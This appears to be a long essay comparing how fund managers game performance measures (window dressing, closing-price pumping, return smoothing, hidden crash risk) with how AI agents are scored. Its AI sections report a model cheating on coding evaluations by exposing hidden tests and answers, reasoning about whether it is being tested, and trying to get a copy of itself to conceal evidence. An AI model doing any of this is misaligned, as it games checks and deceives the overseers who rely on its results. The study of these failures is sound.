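A fund that gains 15 percent while its index gains 18 percent has lagged its market. A client who didn't make that comparison would reward managers for rising markets and dismiss them for falling ones. Despite their criticism, Baker and colleagues accept that a familiar benchmark makes it easier to see a manager's skill and the risks taken. A client with ten managers also needs to know roughly what each one holds. If all ten are free to move into the same shares, she may end up with far more money in those shares than she intended.

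Roll himself suspected that staying close to an index has another advantage, because it limits the damage from estimation errors. The table assumes that everyone knows the true expected returns and volatilities, but real managers estimate them from limited data, and an optimizer tends to put the most money where the estimates are too favourable. A portfolio that looks inefficient on paper may therefore do better in practice than the supposedly efficient one.

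*Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2022) defends benchmarks as a way to correct for differences in how much risk managers and clients want. A cautious manager who receives good news will buy less than a bold client would like. The client can't order her to buy more, because only the manager has seen the news. But the client can tie part of the fee to a riskier benchmark, raising it when the manager beats the benchmark and cutting it when she falls short. This moves the portfolio towards the client's preferred level of risk. In the paper's model, some clients get at least 98 percent of the value of the manager's information this way. The result is theoretical, and the benchmark remains somewhat inefficient because the client has to choose it without the manager's information.

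That limitation applies to most attempts to fix Roll's problem by improving the index. A client who knew which portfolio was efficient could name it as the benchmark, but then she would have little need for the manager.

### AI agents judged against a reference

Developers often train language models against something very like a benchmark. They start with an existing version of the model, called the reference policy, and reward the new version for better answers while penalizing it for moving away from the reference. With a common form of the penalty, the new model maximizes

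expected reward − *β* × KL(new model, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by *e* raised to the power of (reward/*β*), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

This solution has the same property as Roll's. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the right one earns a reward higher by *β*. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 2.7, whatever the reference policy was. The new model therefore gives the right answer 73 percent of the time if the reference gave it half the time, but only 23 percent if the reference gave it 10 percent of the time. The second model does worse because its reference was worse, which can happen even when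 the reward is perfectly accurate and the model has no salary to protect.

A developer could reduce *β*, but the penalty limits how far a model can go wrong by keeping it near a tolerable reference, a purpose that fund clients would recognize. Rewards for language models are incomplete measures, like the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so without the penalty a model may find bad answers that score well.

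Other developers score an agent by comparing its answers with those of a competing model. Copying the competitor is then equivalent to holding the index. Suppose an agent that answers independently would win 55 of 100 comparisons and lose 45. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, its expected score is 10 from answering independently and 0 from copying, so it doesn't copy. If a loss subtracts two points, the expected score from answering independently falls to −35, and copying becomes the better policy. Any mistakes the two models share would produce ties, so the score would not reveal them.

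These calculations assume agents that optimize exactly, which real training only approximates. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same reward and penalty but against reference policies with different known flaws, then measure how much of each flaw remained. If the odds of a correct answer rose by the same factor in every copy, the remaining flaws would have come from the references.

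As with the fee in closet indexing, a company could charge a premium for a model that behaves almost exactly like a cheaper one. The training penalty could explain why the two models behave alike, but the company receives the premium.

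## Being judged on reporting dates and reported values

Comparing a fund with its index requires a start date and an end date, and the manager knows both in advance. Alder's clients look at the fund's value on the last trading day of December. If the manager can raise that figure, the year's return looks better, even if the fund's investments are worth no more than before.

Suppose Alder starts at $500 million and its investments really gain 10 percent a year. On the last day of the first year, the manager raises the reported value from $550 million to $555 million.

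| Reported return | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21% |
| $5 million added at the end of the first year | 11.0% | 9.0% | 21% |
| $5 million added at the end of both years | 11.0% | 9.9% | 22% |

Adding the $5 million once raises the first year's return but lowers the second's, which is measured from the inflated figure. To avoid that drop, the manager has to inflate the value again. But even a single addition helps the manager if clients decide after one year, or if the strong year attracts more money than the weak year drives away.

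A manager can gain this way only by knowing the reporting date, influencing what is recorded that day, and shifting the cost to where clients don't count it.

### Selling the losers before anyone looks

A fund that held a share through a 40 percent fall can sell it a few days before publishing its holdings. The loss stays in the fund's return, but the share doesn't appear on the published list. Economists call this window dressing, a term that also covers buying recent winners so that they appear on the list.

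*Window Dressing by Pension Fund Managers* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) covers 769 pension funds with $129 billion in assets. The managers tended to oversell shares that had done badly, and these sales sped up in the fourth quarter, when the funds' sponsors examine portfolios closely. Lakonishok and colleagues infer that sponsors judge managers on the individual shares they pick as well as on the total return.

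Lynch, Puckett and Yan (2014), in *Institutions and the turn-of-the-year effect*, found unusual selling by pension funds in the last trading days of December, concentrated in small companies whose shares had done badly. Investors who pay tax have a reason to sell shares that have lost value in December, because the losses reduce their tax bills. Pension funds generally pay no tax on their gains, so this doesn't explain their selling.

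Other researchers have looked for window dressing and not found it. *Do Institutions Window Dress?* (1994) examined more than 1,000 institutions between 1985 and 1988 and found no systematic shift towards larger or less risky companies at year-end. That result is only weak evidence on whether managers swap losers for equally risky winners. *The Year-End Trading Activities of Institutional Investors*, by Hu, McLean and colleagues, used institutions' daily trades, which are more direct evidence than quarterly lists. Ang (2014) summarises its findings as inconsistent with window dressing.

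In *Window dressing in mutual funds*, Agarwal, Gay and Ling reply that only some funds window-dress, and that grouping trades by fund company can hide them. They examined 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 American share funds between 1998 and 2008. One of their measures is the return that a fund's disclosed end-of-quarter holdings would have earned over the whole quarter, minus the fund's actual return. If the disclosed shares would have returned 9 percent after costs and the fund returned 2 percent, the gap is 7 percentage points.

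Their other measure ranks funds from 1 to 100 on performance, on how much they hold in recent winners and on how little they hold in recent losers, with 1 as the best rank:

Rank Gap = [performance rank − (winner rank + loser rank) / 2] / 200

A fund that ranks 90th on performance, 10th on winners and 20th on losers gets a high score, 0.375 out of a maximum of 0.495, because its list of holdings looks far better than its results.

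Agarwal and colleagues also tried to explain why only some managers tidy their lists of holdings. If investors were always fooled or never fooled, all managers would make the same choice. But investors see the quarter's return at once and may wait up to 60 days for the list. If the fund does well during those 60 days, they may decide that the manager has become better at picking shares. If it does badly, they suspect window dressing and take their money elsewhere. A manager who tidies the list at the end of a poor quarter is therefore betting that the fund will do well over the next two months.

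Investor flows fit this account, though the evidence for the penalty was stronger than for the reward. After a bad 60 days, funds with a large gap received significantly less money than other funds in three of four versions of the test. After a good 60 days they received more, but the difference was significant in only one version. Investors also respond to the listed holdings. Among funds with similar past performance, a fund with an extra 10 percent of its assets in recent winners received extra inflows of about 0.6 percent of its assets in the next quarter. An extra 10 percent in recent losers reduced inflows by about 1 percent of assets.

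Buying winners and selling losers is expensive. It cost the tenth of funds with the largest gap on the first measure 0.144 percent of their assets in one quarter.

The main rival explanation is momentum trading, which means buying recent winners in the hope that they will keep rising. Momentum traders buy winners all the time, so their exposure to winners should stay fairly even within a quarter. Among the suspected window dressers, that exposure rose in the quarter's last month in all six versions of the test, and the rise was significant in five. Funds with larger gaps also did worse afterwards, the opposite of what a successful momentum strategy would produce. It is harder to rule out a manager who honestly gave up on a bad approach halfway through the quarter. She would have poor results and a good list of holdings, like a window dresser, which is why investors wait for more evidence.

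An unpaid program scored only on returns would not window dress, because the trades cost money and can't change a return the fund has already earned. It would have a reason to if its score also depended on what someone thought of its reported holdings. Window dressing therefore requires a reader whose impression affects what happens to the agent, but not private gain. Ma and colleagues cite a study of stricter non-compete clauses, which make losing a job worse for a fund manager. Managers under these clauses improved their performance and took less risk, but they also window dressed more.

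### Pushing up the closing price

A manager can raise her fund's daily price by pushing up the closing prices of the shares it holds. Suppose Alder owns 1 million shares in a small company, priced at $20 each. Just before the market closes on the last day of December, the manager buys another 10,000 and pushes the price to $20.40. Alder's reported value rises by $400,000. If the price falls back the next morning, she has overpaid by at most $4,000. This practice is called portfolio pumping, and regulators consider it illegal.

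In *Leaning for the Tape*, Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) found signs of it in the daily returns of 2,829 funds between 1985 and 1997. On an ordinary day, about half the funds beat the S&P 500.

| Share of funds beating the S&P 500 | Last day of the period | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 80% | 37% |
| Other quarter-ends | 62% | 40% |

The average fund beat the index by about 0.53 percentage points on the last day of the year and trailed it by about 0.25 the next day. The swing was larger for funds that held small companies, whose prices are easier to move.

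Some innocent explanations fit only part of this pattern. Selling for tax reasons ends with the year, so it can't explain the pattern at the end of March, June and September. Regular monthly savings would push prices up at every month-end, but there was little sign of inflated prices at the end of the other eight months. Carhart and colleagues also found that in the last half-hour of the year, shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose by about 1.1 percentage points more than usual, and the number of trades across the market was 17 percent above normal.

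They then asked which funds had inflated prices. The effect was strongest among the funds that were already doing best. On the last day of the year, the top 5 percent beat the index by an average of 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the rest, and lost more the next day. Inflows respond most strongly to differences among the best performers, so these managers had the most to gain from another fraction of a point. The annual returns showed no sign that managers just behind the index had inflated prices to get past it. That would have left more funds just above the index than just below, but out of 15,541 yearly results, 86 fell a tenth of a percentage point short of the index, 81 matched it and 74 beat it by a tenth.

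Funds often own the same shares, so a fund can benefit from another manager's purchases without doing anything, which makes it hard to count the managers responsible. A more serious problem is that in Hu and colleagues' data, institutions bought less than usual at year-end, and prices rose because institutions also held back from selling. Ang describes this as still consistent with pumping, since a manager who wants a high closing price has a reason not to sell. But managers might also have held back because they were on holiday. The price evidence therefore shows more firmly that year-end values were too high than why they were.

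At least one firm, Canada's RT Capital Management, has admitted marking up prices at month-ends and quarter-ends. It paid C$3.08 million in 2000 after the admission. When a fund's price is pumped, investors who buy in at the inflated price lose money to those who sell that day. The buyers can include savers whose contributions go in automatically on the last day of the month.

A trading program can learn to inflate the fund's year-end value without being offered a bonus. If its developer scores it on the fund's value at the close on December 31 and lets it trade until then, late purchases will raise its score, so training will make them more common. If the developer instead scores it on the equally weighted sum of its quarterly returns, the inflation largely cancels out, as in the second row of Alder's table. Real managers are evaluated in a way that is closer to the first method.

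### Values without a market price

Pumping requires a trade because the market sets the closing price. But many hedge funds own assets that rarely trade, such as unusual bonds or loans, so someone has to estimate their value. This gives the manager much more direct control over the fund's record.

In 2004 Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov modelled what happens when such estimates lag behind the truth. The return that a fund reports for month *t* is a weighted average of its true returns in recent months:

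reported return = *θ*₀*R*ₜ + *θ*₁*R*ₜ₋₁ + *θ*₂*R*ₜ₋₂

where *R*ₜ is the true return in month *t* and the weights *θ* add up to one. The average return doesn't change, but the ups and downs partly cancel. If the true returns are independent from month to month, the reported variance equals the true variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so the reported volatility is about 62 percent of the true figure. A Sharpe ratio based on the monthly reports comes out 1.6 times too high.

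Smoothing also makes consecutive reported returns correlated, because each report contains part of the previous month's return. In this example the correlation is 0.55, although the true returns have none. Getmansky and her co-authors applied their model to 908 hedge funds and concluded that illiquidity and smoothed returns were the most likely reason for the strong month-to-month correlations in hedge fund returns.

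Smoothing can happen without dishonesty. If a bond last traded three weeks ago and the fund uses that price, the reported value leaves out any change since then. A manager who deliberately spread a loss over three months could produce the same weights, so the correlation alone can't show whether the smoothing was deliberate. The harm to clients is the same in both cases. If a fund has lost 10 percent but has reported only 5, a client who leaves takes $95 for a holding worth $90, and the clients who stay pay the difference.

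In 2009, Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool combined the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses, with a sharp break at zero. Stale prices shouldn't cause such a break, because they hide small gains and small losses alike. The break was missing in funds that held easily traded assets, and it disappeared in the three months leading up to an audit. Bollen and Pool concluded that some managers avoid reporting losses to attract and keep investors.

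The strongest objection, made by Philippe Jorion and Christopher Schwarz in 2014, is that hedge funds report returns after deducting a share of any profit. A 20 percent fee turns gains between 0 and 1.25 percent into gains between 0 and 1 percent and leaves losses unchanged. This puts 25 percent more results just above zero even if nobody lies. However, the fee formula doesn't change before an audit, so fees alone don't explain why the break disappeared then.

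Mutual funds, which mostly hold traded shares, show no clear break at zero. Of the yearly results Carhart and colleagues examined, 25 were a tenth of a point below zero, 31 were at zero and 34 were a tenth above, a difference small enough to be chance. Yearly and monthly returns aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that managers shade results more when they set the values themselves.

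Some funds misreport what they own rather than what it is worth. Ma and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Chen, Cohen and Gurun found that some bond funds held riskier bonds than they reported. Morningstar, a company that grades funds, gave these funds higher ratings as a result, and the ratings brought in money.

Smoothing is the least demanding of these failures under the replacement test. A program that is allowed to report any value within a plausible range and is scored on the Sharpe ratio will report a smooth series, because smoothing raises that ratio. If it is scored on the final value, it will report the top of the range on the last day. If it earns a point for every month without a loss, it will report small losses as small gains. Smoothing can also spread without any agent choosing it, because clients who keep the funds with the highest Sharpe ratios will tend to keep those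 with the stalest prices. Checking reported values against later sale prices could stop both the misreporting and this selection without changing anyone's pay.

### Coding agents that pass without solving the task

AI agents that write software can be judged on a similar record, their test results. A developer wants a program that works, but usually checks whether it passes a set of tests. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the agent can earn credit for passing today even if a later loss cuts the firm's income from the software. As with a pumped share price, the loss comes after the result has been recorded.

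In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

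METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

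| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

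These results show that an agent without a salary will sometimes improve its record without doing the task. They don't show that it was trying to maximize METR's score. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so the model may have lowered its official result by cheating. It could have learned to cheat in training, if passing hidden tests was rewarded there, or it may have misjudged what METR would accept. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. If an experimenter told GPT-5.6 Sol, in several wordings, that graders would reject exploits, and it kept cheating, that would suggest a private interest in passing tests.

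Tests can also fail correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. Among 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent can solve such a problem properly and still fail, so it gains more from learning what the test expects than from writing better software. In August 2026, METR concluded that the agents involved in the previous month's attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

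### Knowing that a test is under way

A fund manager can behave differently at the end of December because she knows the date. An AI model can likewise behave differently if it recognizes a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial situational awareness, meaning it could work out a good deal about its own circumstances. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good safety record would be poor evidence of how it behaves in its other work.

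A manager knows the reporting dates, but a model has to guess whether it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of tasks when it thinks it is in a test and on 10 percent otherwise. It recognizes 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real jobs for tests. Testers would see it misbehave on 2.8 percent of tasks, and users on 9.1 percent. If a new version recognized 95 percent of tests but was otherwise the same, the testers' figure would fall to about 1.5 percent and the users' figure would stay at 9.1 percent.

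METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because a developer that catches and reports obvious faults would probably also catch more dangerous ones. If later models show far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. Fund clients run a similar risk when they punish managers for losing investments on their lists of holdings, because managers may respond by selling those investments just before the list comes out.

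A test differs from a reporting date in what happens afterwards. Pumping moves performance from January into December, so a researcher can look for a drop the day after the reporting date. A model that behaves well in a test doesn't have to behave worse later to make up for it, and the test record contains no such drop. Testers have to compare the record with the model's behaviour in real use, which perhaps only the developer can see. A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse, because hidden tests and answer files give it something to exploit that most ordinary jobs don't contain.

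A developer can give identical copies of a model the same task, with and without the signs of a test, whereas researchers studying fund managers can't rerun the last day of December without the reporting date. If the copies behave differently, the signs are the likely cause. If they behave the same, the developer may have removed the wrong signs, because a model can pick up on details that people overlook.

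## Being judged on a short track record

When a manager inflates prices in December, her returns suffer in January, so the manipulation shows up in the next period's figures. A manager who sells insurance against rare events collects premiums every year, but the large loss has no fixed date and may not come until long after her clients have judged her.

Suppose a fund insures others against a crash that has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year. The fund earns 10 percent in a calm year and loses 55 percent in a crash, so its average return is 6.75 percent. The chance that its record contains no crash is 77 percent after five years, 60 percent after ten and 36 percent after twenty. Until a crash comes, clients see a return of 10 percent every year. Checking the returns monthly wouldn't help, because sixty monthly figures cover the same five years.

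### Copying a record without the skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how good a record an unskilled manager can produce in this way. They adapted David Gale's argument about the board game Chomp. Gale proved that the first player has a winning strategy, without identifying it, by showing that the first player could steal any winning strategy the second player had. In Foster and Young's version, an unskilled manager copies a skilled manager's returns without knowing how she earns them.

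Let *xₜ* be the factor by which a fund outgrows its benchmark in year *t*, so that 1.10 means an excess return of 10 percent. Take any series *x*₁ to *x_T* in which no year falls below 1. The theorem states that a manager without skill can reproduce the whole series with a probability of at least

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x_T*)

The proof builds the record one year at a time. Suppose the fund has $100 million and the target is 1.10. Leaving out interest, the manager proceeds as follows:

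1. He sells options that each pay $1 if a share index ends below a certain level, and nothing otherwise. He picks the level at which each option costs 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9.1 cents.
2. He sells 110 million of them and collects $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the $110 million and has beaten its benchmark by 10 percent. If it doesn't, the buyers take everything.

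A price of 9.1 cents for a $1 payout implies a 9.1 percent chance of paying out. Since shares on average rise faster than deposits, the true chance is no higher, so the fund has at least a 90.9 percent (1/1.10) chance of surviving. The manager can do all this in a single day and hold the benchmark for the rest of the year. If he repeats it for ten years, the fund's chance of surviving is 1.1⁻¹⁰, or about 38.6 percent.

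These odds make the strategy lucrative. Suppose deposits pay 5 percent and the fund charges 2 percent of its assets plus 20 percent of any return above the deposit rate. In the first year $100 million grows to $115.5 million, and the fee is $4.41 million. Foster and Young calculate that over ten years the unskilled manager can expect somewhat more than $40 million in fees, after allowing for the chance of ruin. A skilled manager who earned the same returns with certainty would collect more than $80 million. Foster and Young apply the fee rate to the fund's value at the end of each year instead of the start, which slightly inflates both totals. Correcting this gives about $42 million for the unskilled manager and $74 million for the skilled one.

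The unskilled manager's investors end up with about $286 million if the fund survives and nothing if it doesn't. On average that is $110 million, compared with $163 million from leaving the money on deposit.

The theorem also limits what a client can learn from returns. If every unskilled manager uses this strategy, a perfect ten-year record multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. With 50 skilled managers and 1,000 unskilled ones, about 386 of the unskilled managers would still have perfect records after ten years, so only 11 percent of the managers with such records would be skilled. Because small, steady gains are the easiest to fake, a client would need 233 years of 2 percent excess returns to multiply the odds by 100, compared with 48 years of 10 percent.

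Foster and Young assume that clients see returns but not positions. Many hedge funds do keep their positions private, but a client who saw this fund's positions would notice the options. A cautious manager might also refuse a 9 percent yearly risk of ruin. Foster and Young reply that he could spread the risk by starting several funds that appear to be separately managed, each making an independent bet.

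### The manager who deceives himself

Some managers who sell hidden risk do so knowingly, while others think they can outsmart the market but have only been lucky. Foster and Young argue that, for investors, "the outcome is essentially the same irrespective of the managers' intentions".

This follows from the proof, in which the investors' losses depend only on what the fund sold and at what price. A client therefore learns little about her risk by checking whether her manager is honest. The self-deceived manager would answer every question truthfully and keep his own savings in the fund, as many of the Canadian advisers did, but his fund would be as likely to collapse as the con artist's.

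Some ordinary strategies carry this kind of risk without anyone setting out to hide it. In merger arbitrage, a fund buys shares in a company that another firm has agreed to take over. It makes a small gain if the deal goes through and a large loss if it collapses. Mitchell and Pulvino found that the returns resemble those from selling options. Agarwal and Naik found a similar pattern in many hedge funds that invest in shares. Foster and Young caution that this doesn't prove the managers pursue it consciously.

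Foster and Young still assume that both kinds of manager want to maximize their fees, which draws them to high-risk strategies. Without that assumption, the probability of reproducing a record stays the same, because the calculation doesn't involve fees, but the manager no longer has an obvious reason to try. At fair prices, the trade gains 10 percent with probability 10/11 and loses everything with probability 1/11, so its average excess return is zero. If a developer scored an unpaid program on its average return over many simulated years, including crashes, the program would score the same on average with or without the trade.

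A score that limits how much a crash can count rewards the program for making the trade. If the developer counts the years in which the program beats its benchmark, selling the options wins in 10 years out of 11, and losing everything lowers the score no more than trailing by a tenth of a point. The developer would create the same bias by dismissing runs that end in bankruptcy as failed experiments, or by training the program on a history without a crash. Foster and Young's proof also relies on a limit of this kind, since the manager's fee never falls below zero.

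Under the replacement test, managers can fail their clients without any private gain if the score has a floor or the record is too short to contain the loss. Selection can also favour managers who sincerely believe their strategy is safe, because until a crash their records look as steady as a con artist's.

### Why the Sharpe ratio favours rare large losses

A manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio by taking on hidden crash risk, even though volatile funds usually get lower ratios. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) showed that this is possible even if the record is long enough to include crashes at their true frequency.

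Part of the problem is that the Sharpe ratio counts unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better. Each year from 1981 to 1999, she buys that half and bets against the other. She earns 64 percent a year on average and 46 percent in her worst year, yet her Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 because she earns far more in some years than in others. If she gave up everything she earned above 46 percent each year, her returns would never vary and the ratio would be infinite.

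A manager can do better than throw gains away, because she can sell them. A call option pays its buyer when prices rise above a set level, so a manager who sells calls on her own shares gives up large gains in return for cash now. Selling put options, the kind of crash insurance that Alder sold, brings in more cash but adds to her losses when prices fall sharply. The payoff with the highest possible Sharpe ratio combines both effects. In outcome *i*, its excess return is

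*xᵢ* = *m* + (*m*/*S*²)(1 − *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

where *m* is the average excess return, *S* is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio, *pᵢ* is the true probability of the outcome, and *qᵢ* is the probability implied by the price of insurance against it. Investors pay more for crash insurance than the odds alone would justify, so *q* is larger than *p* in a crash. The formula therefore puts the largest losses there. It requires no ability to predict returns.

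Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much this could raise the ratio for a share index with an expected return and volatility of 15 percent each, when deposits pay 5 percent.

| Portfolio held for a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index and sold calls | 0.731 |
| Index, sold calls and sold puts | 0.743 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.748 |

An ordinary index fund would need to earn about 2 percentage points more a year to match the last row. The best payoff beats the index only when the index returns between about −4 and 25 percent, and it does much worse than the index in a crash.

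The gain is much smaller over shorter periods. With monthly returns, the highest possible ratio in this example is only 1.4 percent above the index's. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, also found that option trading is a weak way to fake skill when options are priced by the Black–Scholes formula, because it would take thousands of monthly returns for the false outperformance to become statistically significant. Faking skill is much easier when options cost more than the market's actual volatility justifies, and Guasoni and colleagues note that selling calls on the S&P 500 has produced significant outperformance. A client can't tell from a short record whether the extra income is a genuine reward for supplying insurance or payment for a crash that hasn't happened yet.

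A manager can also raise her Sharpe ratio by changing how much risk she takes partway through the period. Goetzmann and colleagues derived a formula for the average excess return she should aim for, which doesn't take into account what her clients want. Suppose 40 percent of the period has passed, her volatility has been 15 percent, and the best Sharpe ratio she can achieve from now on is 0.6. If her average excess return so far is 14 percent, she should aim for about 8 percent in the remaining time. If it is only 2 percent, she should borrow and aim for about 30 percent.

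The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with a hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that had claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Goetzmann and colleagues, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, write that the ratio appears to have come partly from selling puts on American share indices. The manager reportedly said the fund could lose money only if the shares fell by more than 30 percent.

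### A measure that is harder to game

Together with Goetzmann and Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager could not raise without real skill or information. Their manipulation-proof measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − *ρ*)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) Σ ((1 + *rₜ*)/(1 + *fₜ*))^(1 − *ρ*)]

where *rₜ* is the fund's return in period *t*, *fₜ* is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods and Δ*t* is the length of each in years. The parameter *ρ* controls how heavily losses count. The result, Θ, is the riskless return above the deposit rate that the measure treats as equally good.

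Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, explains which features of the formula prevent gaming. Each period adds its own term to a sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. Because the terms are separate, a manager gains nothing by adjusting her risk to her earlier results. Losses also count more than equal gains, so she can't raise the score just by borrowing to take more risk. With *ρ* = 3 and a risk-free return of zero, a year in which the fund gains 10 percent adds 0.83 to the sum, and a year in which it loses 55 percent adds 4.94, about as much as six years of 10 percent gains.

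The table shows both measures for the insurance fund from the start of this section and for an ordinary share fund, again with *ρ* = 3 and deposits that pay no interest.

| Record | Average return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund: +20% in ten years, −8% in ten | 6.0% | 14.0% | 0.43 | 3.2% |
| Insurance fund: +10% in nineteen years, −55% in one | 6.75% | 14.2% | 0.48 | −1.6% |
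| Insurance fund before its crash: +10% in nineteen years | 10.0% | 0% | Infinite | 9.5% |

When the record includes the crash, the insurance fund scores higher on the Sharpe ratio, but the share fund scores higher on the manipulation-proof measure. Without the crash, the insurance fund scores much higher on both. The manipulation-proof measure corrects how a client weighs the evidence, but it uses only returns that have occurred, so it can't penalize a loss that isn't in the record.

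The ranking can also depend on *ρ*. At *ρ* = 2 the share fund still ranks higher, by 4.1 to 2.6 percent, but at values just above 1 the insurance fund is slightly ahead. Ingersoll and Welch's team used values between 2 and 4, and Maillard (2017) reports in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that Morningstar uses 3 in a very similar measure. Maillard also found that the penalty for moderate tail risk can be small. With *ρ* = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6 percent, lowering skewness (a statistic that is negative when extreme results are mostly losses) by one unit increased the measure's deduction for risk by only 3 percent. This lowers the fund's score by about 0.2 percentage points a year, though the penalty grows quickly at higher volatility or higher *ρ*.

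The measure also depends on honestly reported values. The formula implies that a manager can improve the score by smoothing reported returns, although Rácz writes that this isn't possible. If the share fund reported a gain of 5.07 percent every year instead of alternating between +20 and −8 percent, its score would rise from 3.2 to 4.9 percent, even though its final value would be the same.

Stephen Brown and co-authors turned this weakness into a warning sign, which they call the doubt ratio. They calculate Θ at *ρ* = 2 and again at *ρ* = 3. If the score barely changes, the record shows almost no risk, and the ratio

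Θ(2) / (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

becomes very large. It is about 7 for the share fund and infinite for the insurance fund before its crash. Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and co-authors found 34 with ratios above 150, and other statistical tests flagged about 80 percent of these as suspicious. A high ratio doesn't reveal whether a fund smooths its returns, sells insurance or is truly safe, but it tells a client which funds to investigate.

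Foster and Young argue in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers can manipulate every pay contract but not every performance measure. The difference arises because there is a limit to how much a contract can make a manager lose. With *ρ* = 3, a fund that loses everything gets a score of minus infinity, but no client can charge a manager an infinite penalty. They find that even contracts that penalize poor returns can't separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

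### Ranking AI agents by the quarter

Researchers now rank AI portfolio agents over periods much shorter than a fund manager's usual track record. *NEXTFUND* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models in the first two quarters of 2026. Each model started with $100,000 and could trade shares in seven large companies in each of the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong. The platform reports return, Sharpe ratio, volatility, turnover and the largest fall from a peak.

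The leaders changed from one quarter to the next. In the US market, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 had the best first-quarter return, a loss of 2.9 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash came second to last with a loss of 11.2 percent, then led the second quarter with a gain of 12.2 percent. The rank correlation between the two quarters, calculated from the published returns, was −0.31 in the United States, 0.05 in mainland China and 0.12 in Hong Kong, where 1 would mean that the models finished both quarters in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Eight models and two quarters are too few to show that skill doesn't persist, but first-quarter returns would have been little help in choosing a model for the second quarter.

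A quarterly Sharpe ratio is also a poor guide to sudden losses. Imagine a ninth agent that earned nothing on 63 trading days and lost 90 percent on one. The loss would lower the average return and raise volatility in proportion, so the annualized Sharpe ratio would be about −2.0, the same as if the agent had lost only 50 percent. On the first-quarter US figures, it would have ranked second of nine by Sharpe ratio, ahead of Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, which lost 9.6 percent over the quarter and had a ratio of −4.45. The ninth agent would still rank last by return and by largest fall, which is a good reason to report several measures, as Li and colleagues do.

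NextFund's agents can hold only shares and cash, so they can't use the option selling that Foster and Young describe. Li and colleagues leave derivatives to future work. Their platform also records how each agent reached its decisions, which could reveal risks that returns conceal. In the first US quarter, Kimi's and Qwen's intermediate analyses agreed in about 93 percent of sampled cases, but their final decisions to buy, sell or hold agreed in only 36 percent. Li and colleagues warn that the agents' written reasons may be incomplete or only loosely related to what the model computed.

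### Training on the Sharpe ratio

A ranking affects AI agents mainly when someone uses it to choose among them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, can build the measure behind the ranking into the agent's behaviour. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for training programs on the exact Sharpe ratio, which earlier work had only approximated. The programs traded 11 indices of American industry sectors. Those trained on the exact ratio did significantly better in the training years, but they overfitted, learning patterns that didn't hold in new data.

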